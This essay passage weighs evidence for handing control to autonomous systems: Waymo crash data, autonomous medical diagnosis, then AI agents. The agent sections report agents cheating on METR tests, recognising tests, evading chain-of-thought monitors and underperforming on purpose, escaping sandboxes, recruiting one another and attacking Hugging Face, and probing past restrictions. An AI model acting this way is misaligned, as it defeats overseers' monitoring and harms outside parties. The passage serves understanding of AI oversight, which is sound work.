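Waymo's robotaxis have the longest public record of any driverless cars, long enough to replace some of the assumptions in a safety case with data. In medicine, a few systems now diagnose or clear patients without a doctor, but much less is known about how those patients fare.

### Waymo's figures

Waymo regularly publishes updated crash rates. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. They had 0.01 crashes causing serious injury or death per million miles, compared with 0.21 for human drivers in the same places. The company reports the first three rows below as percentages and differences, and the counts are calculated from those.

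| Crashes with | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% fewer |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% fewer |
| An injury in a pedestrian crash | 93 | 7 | 93% fewer |
| An injury in a cyclist crash | 65 | 9 | 86% fewer |
| An injury in a motorcycle crash | 43 | 8 | 82% fewer |

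Three serious crashes is a small number, but luck can't explain the gap with human drivers. A fleet with three could plausibly average anywhere from 0.6 to 8.8 over the same distance in the long run, which would still be 85% to 99% fewer than human drivers have. Waymo's robotaxis seem to have reduced the risk to pedestrians, unlike Koopman's imagined ones, which tripled it.

The previous update, Waymo's *From the road* (2026), covered 220 million miles and also works out to three serious crashes. Human drivers would be expected to have about eight more over the next 50 million miles, but Waymo's total did not rise. Reporting delays may explain some of this difference, because Waymo counts a crash as serious only when the police report confirms it and marks it "unknown" if the report hasn't arrived. The most recent months are therefore the least certain.

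### How the human benchmark is built

The figures for human drivers start from police crash records and official estimates of miles driven in the counties where Waymo operates. Waymo's researchers include only passenger vehicles and exclude freeways. They count crashed vehicles rather than crashes because a collision between two ordinary cars involves two human drivers, while a collision between a robotaxi and an ordinary car adds only one vehicle to Waymo's total. Nationally, in 2022, there were 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles.

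The researchers then raise the human rate for injury crashes, because about 32% of them go unreported to the police. Without that adjustment, the benchmark would drop from 3.77 to about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's advantage would drop from 82% to 74%. They don't adjust the rates for crashes with serious injuries or airbag deployments, because nobody has a good estimate of how many go unreported.

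The second adjustment is for location. City centres have more crashes per mile than suburbs, so the researchers weight each part of a city by how much Waymo drives there. They can't adjust for time of day, because the official mileage figures are yearly averages. Crash rates are higher late at night, so if robotaxis do more of their driving at night than other cars, the benchmark underestimates how often human drivers would crash if they drove at the same hours.

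In the peer-reviewed paper *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) applied this method to the first 56.7 million miles. The largest reduction was at intersections, where Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes than the benchmark (confidence interval 87% to 99%). None of the 11 crash types was significantly more common among Waymo's cars.

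### An independent count

Kusano and most of his co-authors work for Waymo. The company makes its data available for download, and federal law requires it to report the crashes. Outsiders can therefore check the calculations, but they still have to decide whether the choices behind the benchmark are fair.

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) covers about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. The study comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund, and hasn't yet been peer reviewed. The three researchers read the written account of every crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. At least two of them had to agree on each crash, or all three settled it by discussion. They could also answer "maybe", which they counted as a yes.

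They found 68% fewer crashes than among human drivers, and 81% fewer that caused injury. Their published counts also show how much depends on which crashes count:

| Waymo crashes included | Number | Compared with police-reported human crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Every crash on a public road that Waymo had to report | 372 | 83% more per mile |
| Those a person would report, or might | 64 | 68% fewer |
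| Only those a person would clearly report | 25 | 88% fewer |

The first row is an unfair comparison because, until 2025, companies had to report any contact, while people leave about half of their crashes unreported. Similar raw totals still appear in the news. For example, Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) mentions 797 Waymo crashes in six months of federal reports. Waymo estimates that about 41% of its reported collisions changed each vehicle's speed by less than one mile an hour.

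The results also differ by city. In San Francisco, Teoh and colleagues found only 35% fewer crashes of all severities and 76% fewer with injuries, while Waymo reports 90% fewer with injuries. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers there is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 1.27 in Teoh and colleagues' study. Unreported crashes explain a small part of the difference. Most of the rest probably comes from geography, since Teoh and colleagues' figure covers the whole urban area, while Waymo's gives more weight to the crowded streets where its cars do most of their driving. But even Waymo's full injury rate of 0.67 is 55% below the lower human rate of 1.49 that Teoh and colleagues found across all the cities.

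In Austin they found a crash rate 3% higher than that of human drivers, based on two crashes. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles there and reports 84% fewer injury crashes than the benchmark.

Unlike the fleet in Koopman and Widen's example, Waymo's cars don't seem to attract rear-end collisions. Other drivers ran into the back of them 40% less often than into the back of human-driven cars, though with only 13 such crashes the difference could just about be due to chance. The reduction is larger for other kinds of crash, so rear-end collisions make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with a sixth of those expected of human drivers.

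Nearly half of the cars in these 64 crashes were also empty, so they had no occupants to hurt. This is a real reduction in harm, but it makes the cars seem to drive better than they do. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and that crashes in which they deploy have fallen by 82% too.

### Insurance claims and newer cars

These benchmarks include many older cars, so Koopman and Widen's objection about newer equipment applies to them. Waymo's *New Swiss Re study* (2024) describes a comparison that partly addresses this objection. Swiss Re, which insures other insurers, supplied claims data covering more than 200 billion miles of human driving. The study used liability claims as a stand-in for crashes that were the driver's fault.

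Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars led to nine property damage claims and two injury claims, both of which were still open. Human drivers would have had 78 and 26 over the same distance. Newer safety equipment explains very little of this gap, because Waymo still had 86% fewer property claims and 90% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021, which have modern safety equipment.

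In an earlier Waymo study with Swiss Re, trained employees who drove the company's cars by hand for 14.4 million miles while collecting data had 45% fewer injury claims than ordinary drivers. The difference rests on about eight claims and could be chance, but it suggests that a sober professional in the same car would be harder to beat than the average driver. Waymo says it can't calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

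### Deaths, freeways and remote help

We can't tell from the record whether Waymo's cars kill fewer people than human drivers do. About 1.2 people died for every 100 million miles driven in the United States in 2024, which comes to 3.3 deaths over the 271.3 million miles Waymo's cars have driven. In the local figures that Teoh and colleagues collected, human drivers in Waymo's cities were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, not counting freeways. At that rate, they would have been involved in about six over Waymo's distance. This number is higher mainly because it counts every vehicle in a fatal crash.

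Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crash involving a driverless car up to the end of 2024. In January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car. In September 2025 a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, fell into the road and was hit by a passing car, according to *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*. Waymo's car doesn't seem to have caused either death. But if we count human drivers' fatal crashes regardless of fault, we have to count these two as well. If there were no others, a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have two or fewer fatal crashes about 6% of the time, just above the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

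Six deaths is probably also too many to expect, because nearly half of Waymo's police-reportable crashes happened on roads with a speed limit of 25 miles an hour or less, where deaths are less common. Only 8% of human drivers' crashes happened on such roads. Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough to report deaths separately. The large drop in serious injuries is a good reason to expect fewer deaths, but the data don't yet show this directly.

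These comparisons exclude freeways, which account for 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes in these areas. Waymo paused its freeway service in May 2026 to fix how its cars handle construction sites, although federal data showed no crashes at such sites in Phoenix.

The record also reflects the help that the cars get from staff. When a car encounters something confusing, it can request information from a remote employee. Waymo answers critics by citing an outside audit that found the cars still count as autonomous. That label hardly matters to passengers, but anyone using the record to predict how a larger fleet will perform needs to know whether the staff will grow with it. During the San Francisco power cut, the staff couldn't keep up.

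### Failures that averages hide

In the autumn of 2025, Austin's school district counted at least 19 times that Waymo's cars had illegally passed a stopped school bus. Some happened after the company had updated its software to prevent them, and it issued a recall in December. None led to a reported injury, so none appears in the injury figures. Human drivers pass stopped school buses tens of millions of times a year, according to state school transport officials, so it isn't obvious that Waymo was worse. But fining one driver may deter others, whereas every Waymo had the same flaw until engineers found a fix that worked.

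A month later a Waymo hit a child near a school in Santa Monica. Teoh and colleagues note that she was nine, that her injuries were minor and that federal investigators opened a case. According to Waymo, the child ran out from behind a parked SUV and the car braked from 17 miles an hour to under 6 before hitting her. Using its own model, Waymo estimated that an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 miles an hour, with more than five times the energy. That may be right, but the model assumes that the human driver starts at the same speed as the robotaxi, and a careful parent might have been driving more slowly past parked cars at a school.

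This crash counts as a single injury in the statistics, against the 93 pedestrian crashes expected of human drivers. Koopman, quoted by Infobae, thinks such totals can serve as publicity that plays down unusual cases. They can, but they are also the reason to believe the cars prevent more of these crashes than they cause. Engineers can use the individual cases to learn what to repair.

Cruise, a rival owned by General Motors, also had favourable averages. In April 2023 it reported 54% fewer collisions than human drivers over its first million driverless miles. That October, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her and stopped. The car's software wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, so the car then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

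Three weeks later, California suspended Cruise's permits. The state's motor vehicle department said that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented the crash by leaving out the dragging when it first described it. Cruise disputed this at the time, but in 2024 it admitted giving federal investigators a false report. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

Cruise recalled its software to correct the manoeuvre, but the damage from the false report was harder to repair. Regulators who license driverless cars get most of what they know about a crash from the company's cameras and its own account. If the company conceals one bad crash, the rest of its good record loses much of its value as evidence.

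### Companies that publish less

Waymo is the only operator that has published enough mileage data for the public to work out a crash rate, and it does so voluntarily. Tesla began carrying passengers in Austin in June 2025 with an employee on board who could stop the car. Outsiders can't tell whether its record from that period is good or bad, partly because crashes that the employee prevented aren't counted. Tesla also had the written accounts in its federal crash reports for that year withheld as confidential business information, so outsiders can't judge the severity or cause of its crashes the way Teoh and colleagues did for Waymo's.

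*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) partly works around missing mileage data by comparing the mix of crash types across all the companies that report driverless crashes with the mix among human drivers. If intersection crashes are a much smaller share of a fleet's crashes than of human drivers' crashes, its cars are probably relatively good at intersections. But the mix would stay the same if the fleet had ten times as many crashes of every type, so the method can't show whether any company's cars are safe.

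In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), David Harkey, who heads the institute, draws a similar conclusion about the federal data. He accepts that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale", but says the present reporting system isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion. His researchers had to remove hundreds of duplicate reports and read the rest by hand. They want every company to report its miles by month and place.

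### Diagnosis without a doctor

American regulators authorised the first device to make a diagnosis on its own, IDx-DR, in April 2018. It examines photographs of the retina for diabetic damage, which can lead to blindness. A clinic employee takes the photographs, and the software either refers the patient to an eye specialist or recommends another test in a year, without a doctor reviewing the images first.

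Michael Abràmoff and co-authors had tested the software on 900 patients at ten primary care sites. Their preset targets were a sensitivity above 85% and a specificity above 82.5%. It achieved 87.2% and 90.7%, measured against a specialist reading centre that used more detailed images. It therefore missed about one case in eight. That is far from near-perfect, but diabetic eye disease usually develops slowly, so a yearly test can catch cases missed the year before.

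Such a device should often be compared with no examination at all. In a trial published in 2024, Risa Wolf and co-authors offered half of 164 young people with diabetes an autonomous AI eye exam at their diabetes clinic and referred the other half to an eye specialist. Within six months, everyone in the first group had completed an exam, compared with 22% of the second. A test that catches 87% of cases and is given to everyone finds far more disease than a perfect exam that only 22% of patients attend.

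A good trial of one device is weak evidence about its competitors. In 2021 Aaron Lee and co-authors tested seven retinal screening systems on about 311,000 images from American veterans. Sensitivity ranged from 51% to 86%, and most systems did no better than the human graders who had read the images in routine care. Some of the systems were already in clinical use, and the makers of all seven had presumably been satisfied with their own tests.

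ChestLink, software that European rules have allowed on the market since 2022, reports a chest X-ray without a radiologist only if it classifies it as normal with high confidence. A radiologist reads all the others. Louis Plesner and co-authors tested the software on stored X-rays from 1,529 patients at four Danish hospitals. Specialists judged 1,100 of these abnormal, and the software flagged 1,090 of them, or 99.1%. The hospitals' original reports had noted an abnormality in only 72%, although radiologists often leave out minor findings on purpose.

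The software cleared only 130 X-rays, and ten of them, or one in 13, were abnormal, even though the 99.1% sounds close to what the Swedish public asked for in the survey by Arvidsson and colleagues. Only one of the ten had a finding that the specialists considered critical. To be this cautious, the software had to pass 309 of the 429 normal X-rays to a radiologist, so it would have saved the radiologists about 8% of their reading. The researchers used stored images, so they could not see what would happen to the ten patients if no radiologist looked at their X-rays.

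In January 2026, Utah started a pilot in which an AI system from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for about 190 common medicines, excluding opioids and other controlled drugs. Before the launch, Doctronic gave the state data on 500 urgent-care cases, in which the system's treatment plan matched the doctors' 99.2% of the time. Agreement with doctors is weaker evidence than patients' later health, and urgent care is a different task from renewing prescriptions.

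The state therefore added an intermediate stage, in which doctors check the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before they take effect. After that, the system acts on its own. This design is sensible, but 250 renewals are too few to reliably reveal rare errors. If one renewal in 500 is dangerous, perhaps because the patient's kidneys have got worse since the last prescription, there is about a 60% chance that the doctors will see no such case. By the rule of three, 250 renewals without an error would show, with 95% confidence, only that the error rate is below 1.2%. Doctors will catch frequent errors at this stage, but rarer ones may come to light only after they have stopped approving each renewal.

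### Why the evidence comes late

Before its cars had much of a driving record, Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and put its software in place of each driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. The low injury rates since then suggest that the simulations were not badly misleading. But a simulation includes only what its designers thought of, while driving on real streets also tests the cars against school buses, power cuts and an overloaded remote office, and shows how other drivers react to the cars.

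Supervised driving provides some evidence of how often a car would fail on its own, but when the supervisor takes the wheel, engineers have to guess whether the car would have crashed. They learn the actual failure rate only when the car drives without a supervisor.

Starting small makes that first step much less dangerous. Waymo drove 74,000 driverless miles in Phoenix in 2020. On the current benchmark for that city, a car ten times as dangerous as a human driver would have had about a 7% chance of a serious crash over that distance, so a year without one proved almost nothing about the cars' safety. At the average benchmark rate for all five areas, a fleet would have to drive about 14 million miles without a serious crash to show that it is no worse than human drivers.

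A hospital can sometimes learn more about an autonomous system before relying on it than a carmaker can. It can run an X-ray system silently for a year while radiologists read every image as usual, then compare the results without changing any patient's treatment. This method works less well for cars, because each turn of the wheel changes what happens next, and a recording of a human driver doesn't show where the software's own choices would have led. The hospital can count the cases its software misses, but because radiologists catch them during the trial, it will not know how much harm those misses do until radiologists stop reading the images.

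## AI agents: when test behaviour may not predict behaviour in use

A hospital can try out X-ray software silently because the software always does the same task, turning an image into a report. AI agents are harder to try out. An agent is usually a language model connected to tools such as a web browser, an email account or a programming environment, and it chooses its own steps towards a goal the user describes in a sentence or two. The same agent might book a flight and then clear out a company's old files.

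### Why a good record counts for less

The maker of a driverless car can restrict it to mapped roads and list most of the conditions it will meet there. Nobody can write such a list for an agent that accepts any request, so the agent has no fixed operating domain. If it makes ten thousand bookings correctly, that is good evidence that it can be trusted with more bookings, but hardly any evidence that it can be trusted to delete files.

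The record also goes out of date quickly. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was new in June 2026, the company released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and by November its researchers were discussing GPT-6.2 Astra. Suppose a firm's agent does 1,000 tasks a day and a new model replaces it after three months. Even if the firm checks all 90,000 tasks and finds no failures, it can conclude from the rule of three only that the error rate is below about one in 30,000.

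Records may get even shorter, because models may be improving faster. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had up to October 2025. METR thought the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. Before the report came out, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful.

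Tests before release are too brief to make up for a short track record. METR (2026) had ten business days of access to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and used five tasks to test what the model could do. It was assessing whether the model would greatly speed up AI research, not whether it would behave as its makers intended.

### Half the time, or four times in five

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, which is based on tasks that people have also been timed doing. An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that it completes half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that this doesn't measure how long the agent can keep running. METR also calculates an 80% horizon, which is much shorter. For GPT-5, released in August 2025, the 50% horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes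 and the 80% horizon was 25 minutes, according to a forum post by tdo (*tdko's Shortform*, 2025).

Few people would give control of anything dangerous to a system that fails one time in five. To see roughly what a stricter bar would do, assume that the probability of success *p* falls with task length *t* along the S-shaped curve that statisticians call logistic. GPT-5's two figures then give

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = 0.815 × ln(137 / *t*),

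with *t* in minutes.

| Required success rate | Longest task for GPT-5, in human working time |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| 80% | 25 minutes |
| 99% | 29 seconds |
| 99.9% | 2 seconds |

The last two rows extrapolate the curve a long way, so they are only a rough guide. Newer models do much better. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts the 80% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, from early 2026, at four hours, nearly ten times GPT-5's. If Mythos Preview's curve had the same shape, its 99% horizon would still be under five minutes.

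Agents also do worse on companies' own work than on METR's tasks. Naam, a commentator who thinks forecasters have read too much into the horizons, used figures from two AI companies to estimate the task length at which agents' success rate falls to 80%. He got about 9 minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure upwards to allow for unclear or impossible requests. Some of the gap comes from how people measure task length, because a specialist can finish in minutes what takes a generally skilled programmer an hour.

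OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to company figures cited in a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The rate ranged from 25% for writing the code that runs models to 79% for monitoring training runs. OpenAI warned that staff may have changed which tasks they delegated as the models improved.

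*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes METR's November update to its tests, which now include longer tasks and some that call for judgement. In one, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). This matters for delegation because people can check a program automatically, whereas poor judgement may not show for months.

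A time horizon also counts all failures equally, however much damage they do. An agent that deletes the customer database gets the same score for the task as one that gives up.

### One model, three horizons

When METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the results depended on how it scored cheating. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test or uses a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic set-up.

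| How METR scored the cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR doesn't consider any of these a robust measurement. The top of the middle interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

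How to score the cheating depends on the decision the score will inform. An employer who wants to know how often the agent will do a job properly should count it as failure, or perhaps as worse than failure, since an agent that breaks the rules of a test may break rules at work. A security team that wants to know what the agent could manage if it ignored its instructions should look at the higher figures. The cheating rate also doesn't carry over directly to other settings, because METR thinks the wording of the instructions affects it.

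### Running the same task five times

Most tests run each task once. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran each task five times on 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 general-assistant tasks, such as looking up facts online, and 26 customer-service tasks in which the agent could issue refunds or change bookings. If *p* is the share of runs in which a model succeeds at a task, its consistency on that task is

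(2*p* − 1)².

A model scores 1 for consistency if it succeeds in all five runs or fails in all five. It scores 0.36 if it succeeds in four, and 0.04 if it succeeds in three. Consistency was low for all 15 models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Many models also did worse when the researchers reworded the instructions without changing their meaning, although most handled broken tools well. Over two years of releases, overall reliability improved only slightly, while accuracy rose much more.

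Consistency matters because it determines what a user can do about an agent's errors. Suppose two agents each succeed 80% of the time. The first always succeeds at the same 80 tasks out of 100 and fails at the other 20, so its user can give it those 80 and keep the rest. The second has an 80% chance of success at every task, so no task is safe to hand over, and its chance of getting the same task right five times in a row is only 33%. Its user could run it three times and take the majority answer, which would be right about 90% of the time if the errors were independent, but this doesn't work for tasks like sending a payment, where every run has a real effect.

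Recent models estimated their overall chance of success more accurately and broke fewer rules, and most violations were minor. But on the general-assistant tasks, they got no better at telling which of their answers were wrong, which an agent must be able to do to ask for help at the right moment. The study covers two sets of tasks, uses another language model to judge rule-breaking, and doesn't include models released since September. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that an agent that succeeds at 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably at the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when acting on its own.

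### When the agent recognises the test

All of these measurements assume that an agent behaves in a test as it would in use. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, reported on an experimental training run. The model's reasoning showed that it recognised a test in 2% of cases at the start and 20.6% by the end. METR also saw GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about its test environment.

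A model that recognises a test may behave no differently. In the worst case, it never misbehaves when it recognises a test. If such a model misbehaves in 1% of real tasks and recognises 20.6% of tests, testers will measure a rate of 0.79%, which is close to the true rate. If it recognises 95% of tests, they will measure 0.05%, a twentieth of the true rate. Only about 15 of every 300 tests are then informative, so 300 tests without a failure give a 95% upper confidence bound on the error rate of 18% instead of 1%. Testers don't know what share of tests a model recognises, because it can recognise a test without writing that down.

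METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's open cheating somewhat reassuring, because a company that notices such behaviour would probably notice worse. A later model with far fewer visible faults could worry METR more, since it might have learned to hide them. Test results alone therefore can't establish much about how a model will behave in use, and it helps to know how the developer reduced the visible faults. METR praises OpenAI for not penalising models for what they write in their reasoning, because a model penalised for this may learn to leave things out.

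### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, during a test of hacking skills, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and about 700 of those joined the attack, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Many had mistakenly been given impossible tasks. The agents seem to have attacked mainly to find out how the test was scored, and some joined in after recognising that the attack was outside their task.

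OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so only a small minority took part. But more than half of those that found the others took part. Testing agents one at a time would not have measured this, because an agent's behaviour depended on what the other agents were doing. It was an unusual kind of correlated failure, because the agents recruited one another.

The record of earlier models would not have been a good guide either. In July, OpenAI described an internal model that could work towards a goal for a long time. Its persistence made it more useful but also more dangerous. When earlier models ran into a restriction, they stopped and went back to the user, while this one often kept trying and sometimes looked for ways around the restriction.

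The investigation had limits. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. They relied heavily on AI agents to analyse about 1,300 very long transcripts, though they say such agents are often unreliable. OpenAI could remove confidential information, but METR says nothing important to its conclusions was lost, except where the report notes it.

Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta had also seen models escape from their test environments, and that the UK's AI Security Institute had recorded 19 unauthorised actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models. Calculating an error rate from that count would also require the number of runs. According to The Decoder, METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst.

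Tests can also stop a release, which is a point in favour of testing. Reuters reported in September, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because in internal tests it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) confirms that the company held the model back when it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

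It is weaker evidence about whichever model passes next. Suppose an unsafe model has a 10% chance of passing the tests. If the developer retrains it seven times without fixing the underlying fault, and the results are independent, the chance that at least one version passes is

1 − 0.9⁷ ≈ 0.52.

Retraining may of course fix the fault. To find out, the developer needs some tests that it hasn't used to guide the retraining.

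### Reading the model's reasoning

If tests may not predict how a model will behave in use, developers can look for evidence inside the model. The easiest evidence to check is the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts or answers. In several of the incidents, agents wrote plainly that they were doing something they shouldn't.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that this evidence is less dependable for GPT-6 Astra than it was for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When OpenAI instructed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in tests without being detected, and it sometimes got past the monitors on sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no sign of coded messages hidden in ordinary text, and most of the evidence comes from tests in which the model was told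 to evade monitoring.

OpenAI also believes that Astra behaves better. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of its own programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. But the number of flags depends on two things:

flags = cases of misbehaviour × share that the monitors detect.

If Sol misbehaved 100 times and the monitors caught 90% of cases, they would have raised 90 flags. Forty-five flags for Astra could then mean 50 cases with detection still at 90%, or 100 cases with detection down to 45%. Detection has probably not fallen that far, because OpenAI's other tests point to a real improvement and its monitors check actions as well as reasoning. But the change in monitoring could still account for some of the drop in flags, so the simulation is weaker evidence than it looks. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to check models besides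 reading their reasoning.

### Reading the model's internal activity

One such way is an activation probe, a small program that estimates whether the numbers passing through a network match a known pattern, such as the one that accompanies cheating. Those numbers may still reflect something that is missing from the model's written reasoning.

Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes a system that uses probes as its first layer. Other models then review the reasoning and actions, and further agents can investigate the whole transcript before a person steps in. When OpenAI replayed the July incident, the new system raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face.

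The layers are necessary because dangerous actions are rare. Suppose ten actions in a million are dangerous, and a probe catches 99% of them while wrongly flagging 0.1% of the rest. It will catch nearly all ten but also raise about 1,000 false alarms, so only about one flag in 100 will be correct.

The replay is encouraging but limited evidence. OpenAI tested its own system on an incident it had already studied in detail, and the result doesn't show how much the probes contributed. The recorded agents also couldn't react to the new monitoring. A better test came on 20 September, when a model in training reached the internet through a configuration error. The system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

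In October, METR and Redwood Research reported several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI says it has fixed every weakness that affected its working safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this.

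Distribution shift is a concern for probes too, because a probe is itself a learned model. Its makers check it on examples of misbehaviour that they recognise, and those checks may not show whether it would detect, in a later model, a kind of misbehaviour that nobody has labelled.

### Safety cases before training continues

On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to have structured safety documents before continuing any advanced training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for success. Ideally these would be full safety cases, a standard OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star" because new and complex behaviour emerges each time models become more capable.

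OpenAI's proposed guidelines would have developers track how often models recognise tests, and stop if the rate passes a set threshold, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Developers would also store transcripts where agents can't alter them. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* adds that several senior managers would review each case, that any one of them could veto the run, and that a run would pause automatically if nobody answered a serious alarm in time.

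Giving each manager a veto is stricter than a majority vote, but the managers all work for the company that wants the model. The guidelines cover only training, so a run that satisfied them could still produce an agent that should not be given control of anything. A safety case applies only to a given context, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). A developer can describe the context of a training run quite precisely, but for a general-purpose agent in use, the developer would have to make a separate case for each kind of work or restrict what the agent can do.

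IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days after the September breach and resumed on 1 October without live internet access. By November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and again before release. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that on 30 November OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits on AI capabilities, with a first threshold that depends on whether developers can reliably monitor a model.

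OpenAI proposes placing models on a common scale based partly on how well they predict the next piece of text. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes that outsiders can't verify the scores OpenAI has published, and that the measure misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning.

### What limited permissions can justify

An agent doesn't have to be nearly perfect before anyone delegates tasks to it. Under the expected-harm rule, an owner who can't make errors rarer can often make each one less harmful instead. Suppose a shop lets an agent issue refunds of up to $50, and one in 20 is wrong. The errors cost at most $2.50 per refund on average, and less if an accountant can reverse them the next day. That may well be cheaper than paying someone to approve every refund.

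The owner can then extend the agent's permissions in stages as it performs well. Developers use similar limits. When OpenAI released Astra, it reserved the most advanced hacking features for a small group of testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Such partial delegation is reasonable with current agents, provided the limits hold.

The limits, rather than the agent, then have to be almost perfectly reliable. Suppose that in one task in a million the shop's agent gets round its permissions and does $10 million of damage. That adds $10 to the average cost of a task, four times as much as all the wrong refunds. To bring this down to $2.50, the limits would have to fail no more than once in 4 million tasks. By the rule of three, it would take 12 million tasks without a breach to show that they are that reliable.

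A barrier is often easier to check than an agent, because people write it as ordinary software. But a persistent agent looks for weak points, so random trials underestimate the danger. OpenAI therefore has its strongest models attack its barriers. The models found several ways out, which the company says it has fixed. The next model may find others, so developers have to repeat the attacks with each new model.

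Reversing an agent's actions has limits too, since a shop can recover a refund but not a customer list that its agent has emailed to a stranger. Stopping agents also takes time. OpenAI says it can halt its research models within 35 seconds of an order to stop, but 1,000 agents each taking one action a second would take 35,000 actions in that time. Before that, they would keep acting until somebody noticed the problem and gave the order.

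Moving an agent from one stage to the next is the weakest step. A thousand correct refunds under $50 suggest an error rate below 0.3% for refunds of that size, but larger refunds attract more skilful fraud, and an agent that can see its own permissions might behave differently once they change. The owner should at least decide in advance what record would justify the next stage. OpenAI has said that better safeguards could one day justify giving models in training wider internet access, but it didn't say what those improvements would be, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*.

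## What licensing bodies and laws require before control is handed over

Regulators of aircraft and cars have to license a system or refuse it, so unlike OpenAI, they can't put off deciding what evidence is enough. Their rules show what governments accept when refusing has consequences, which survey respondents never had to face. But the rules also reflect lobbying, habit and what inspectors can check.

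### Where one failure in a billion hours came from

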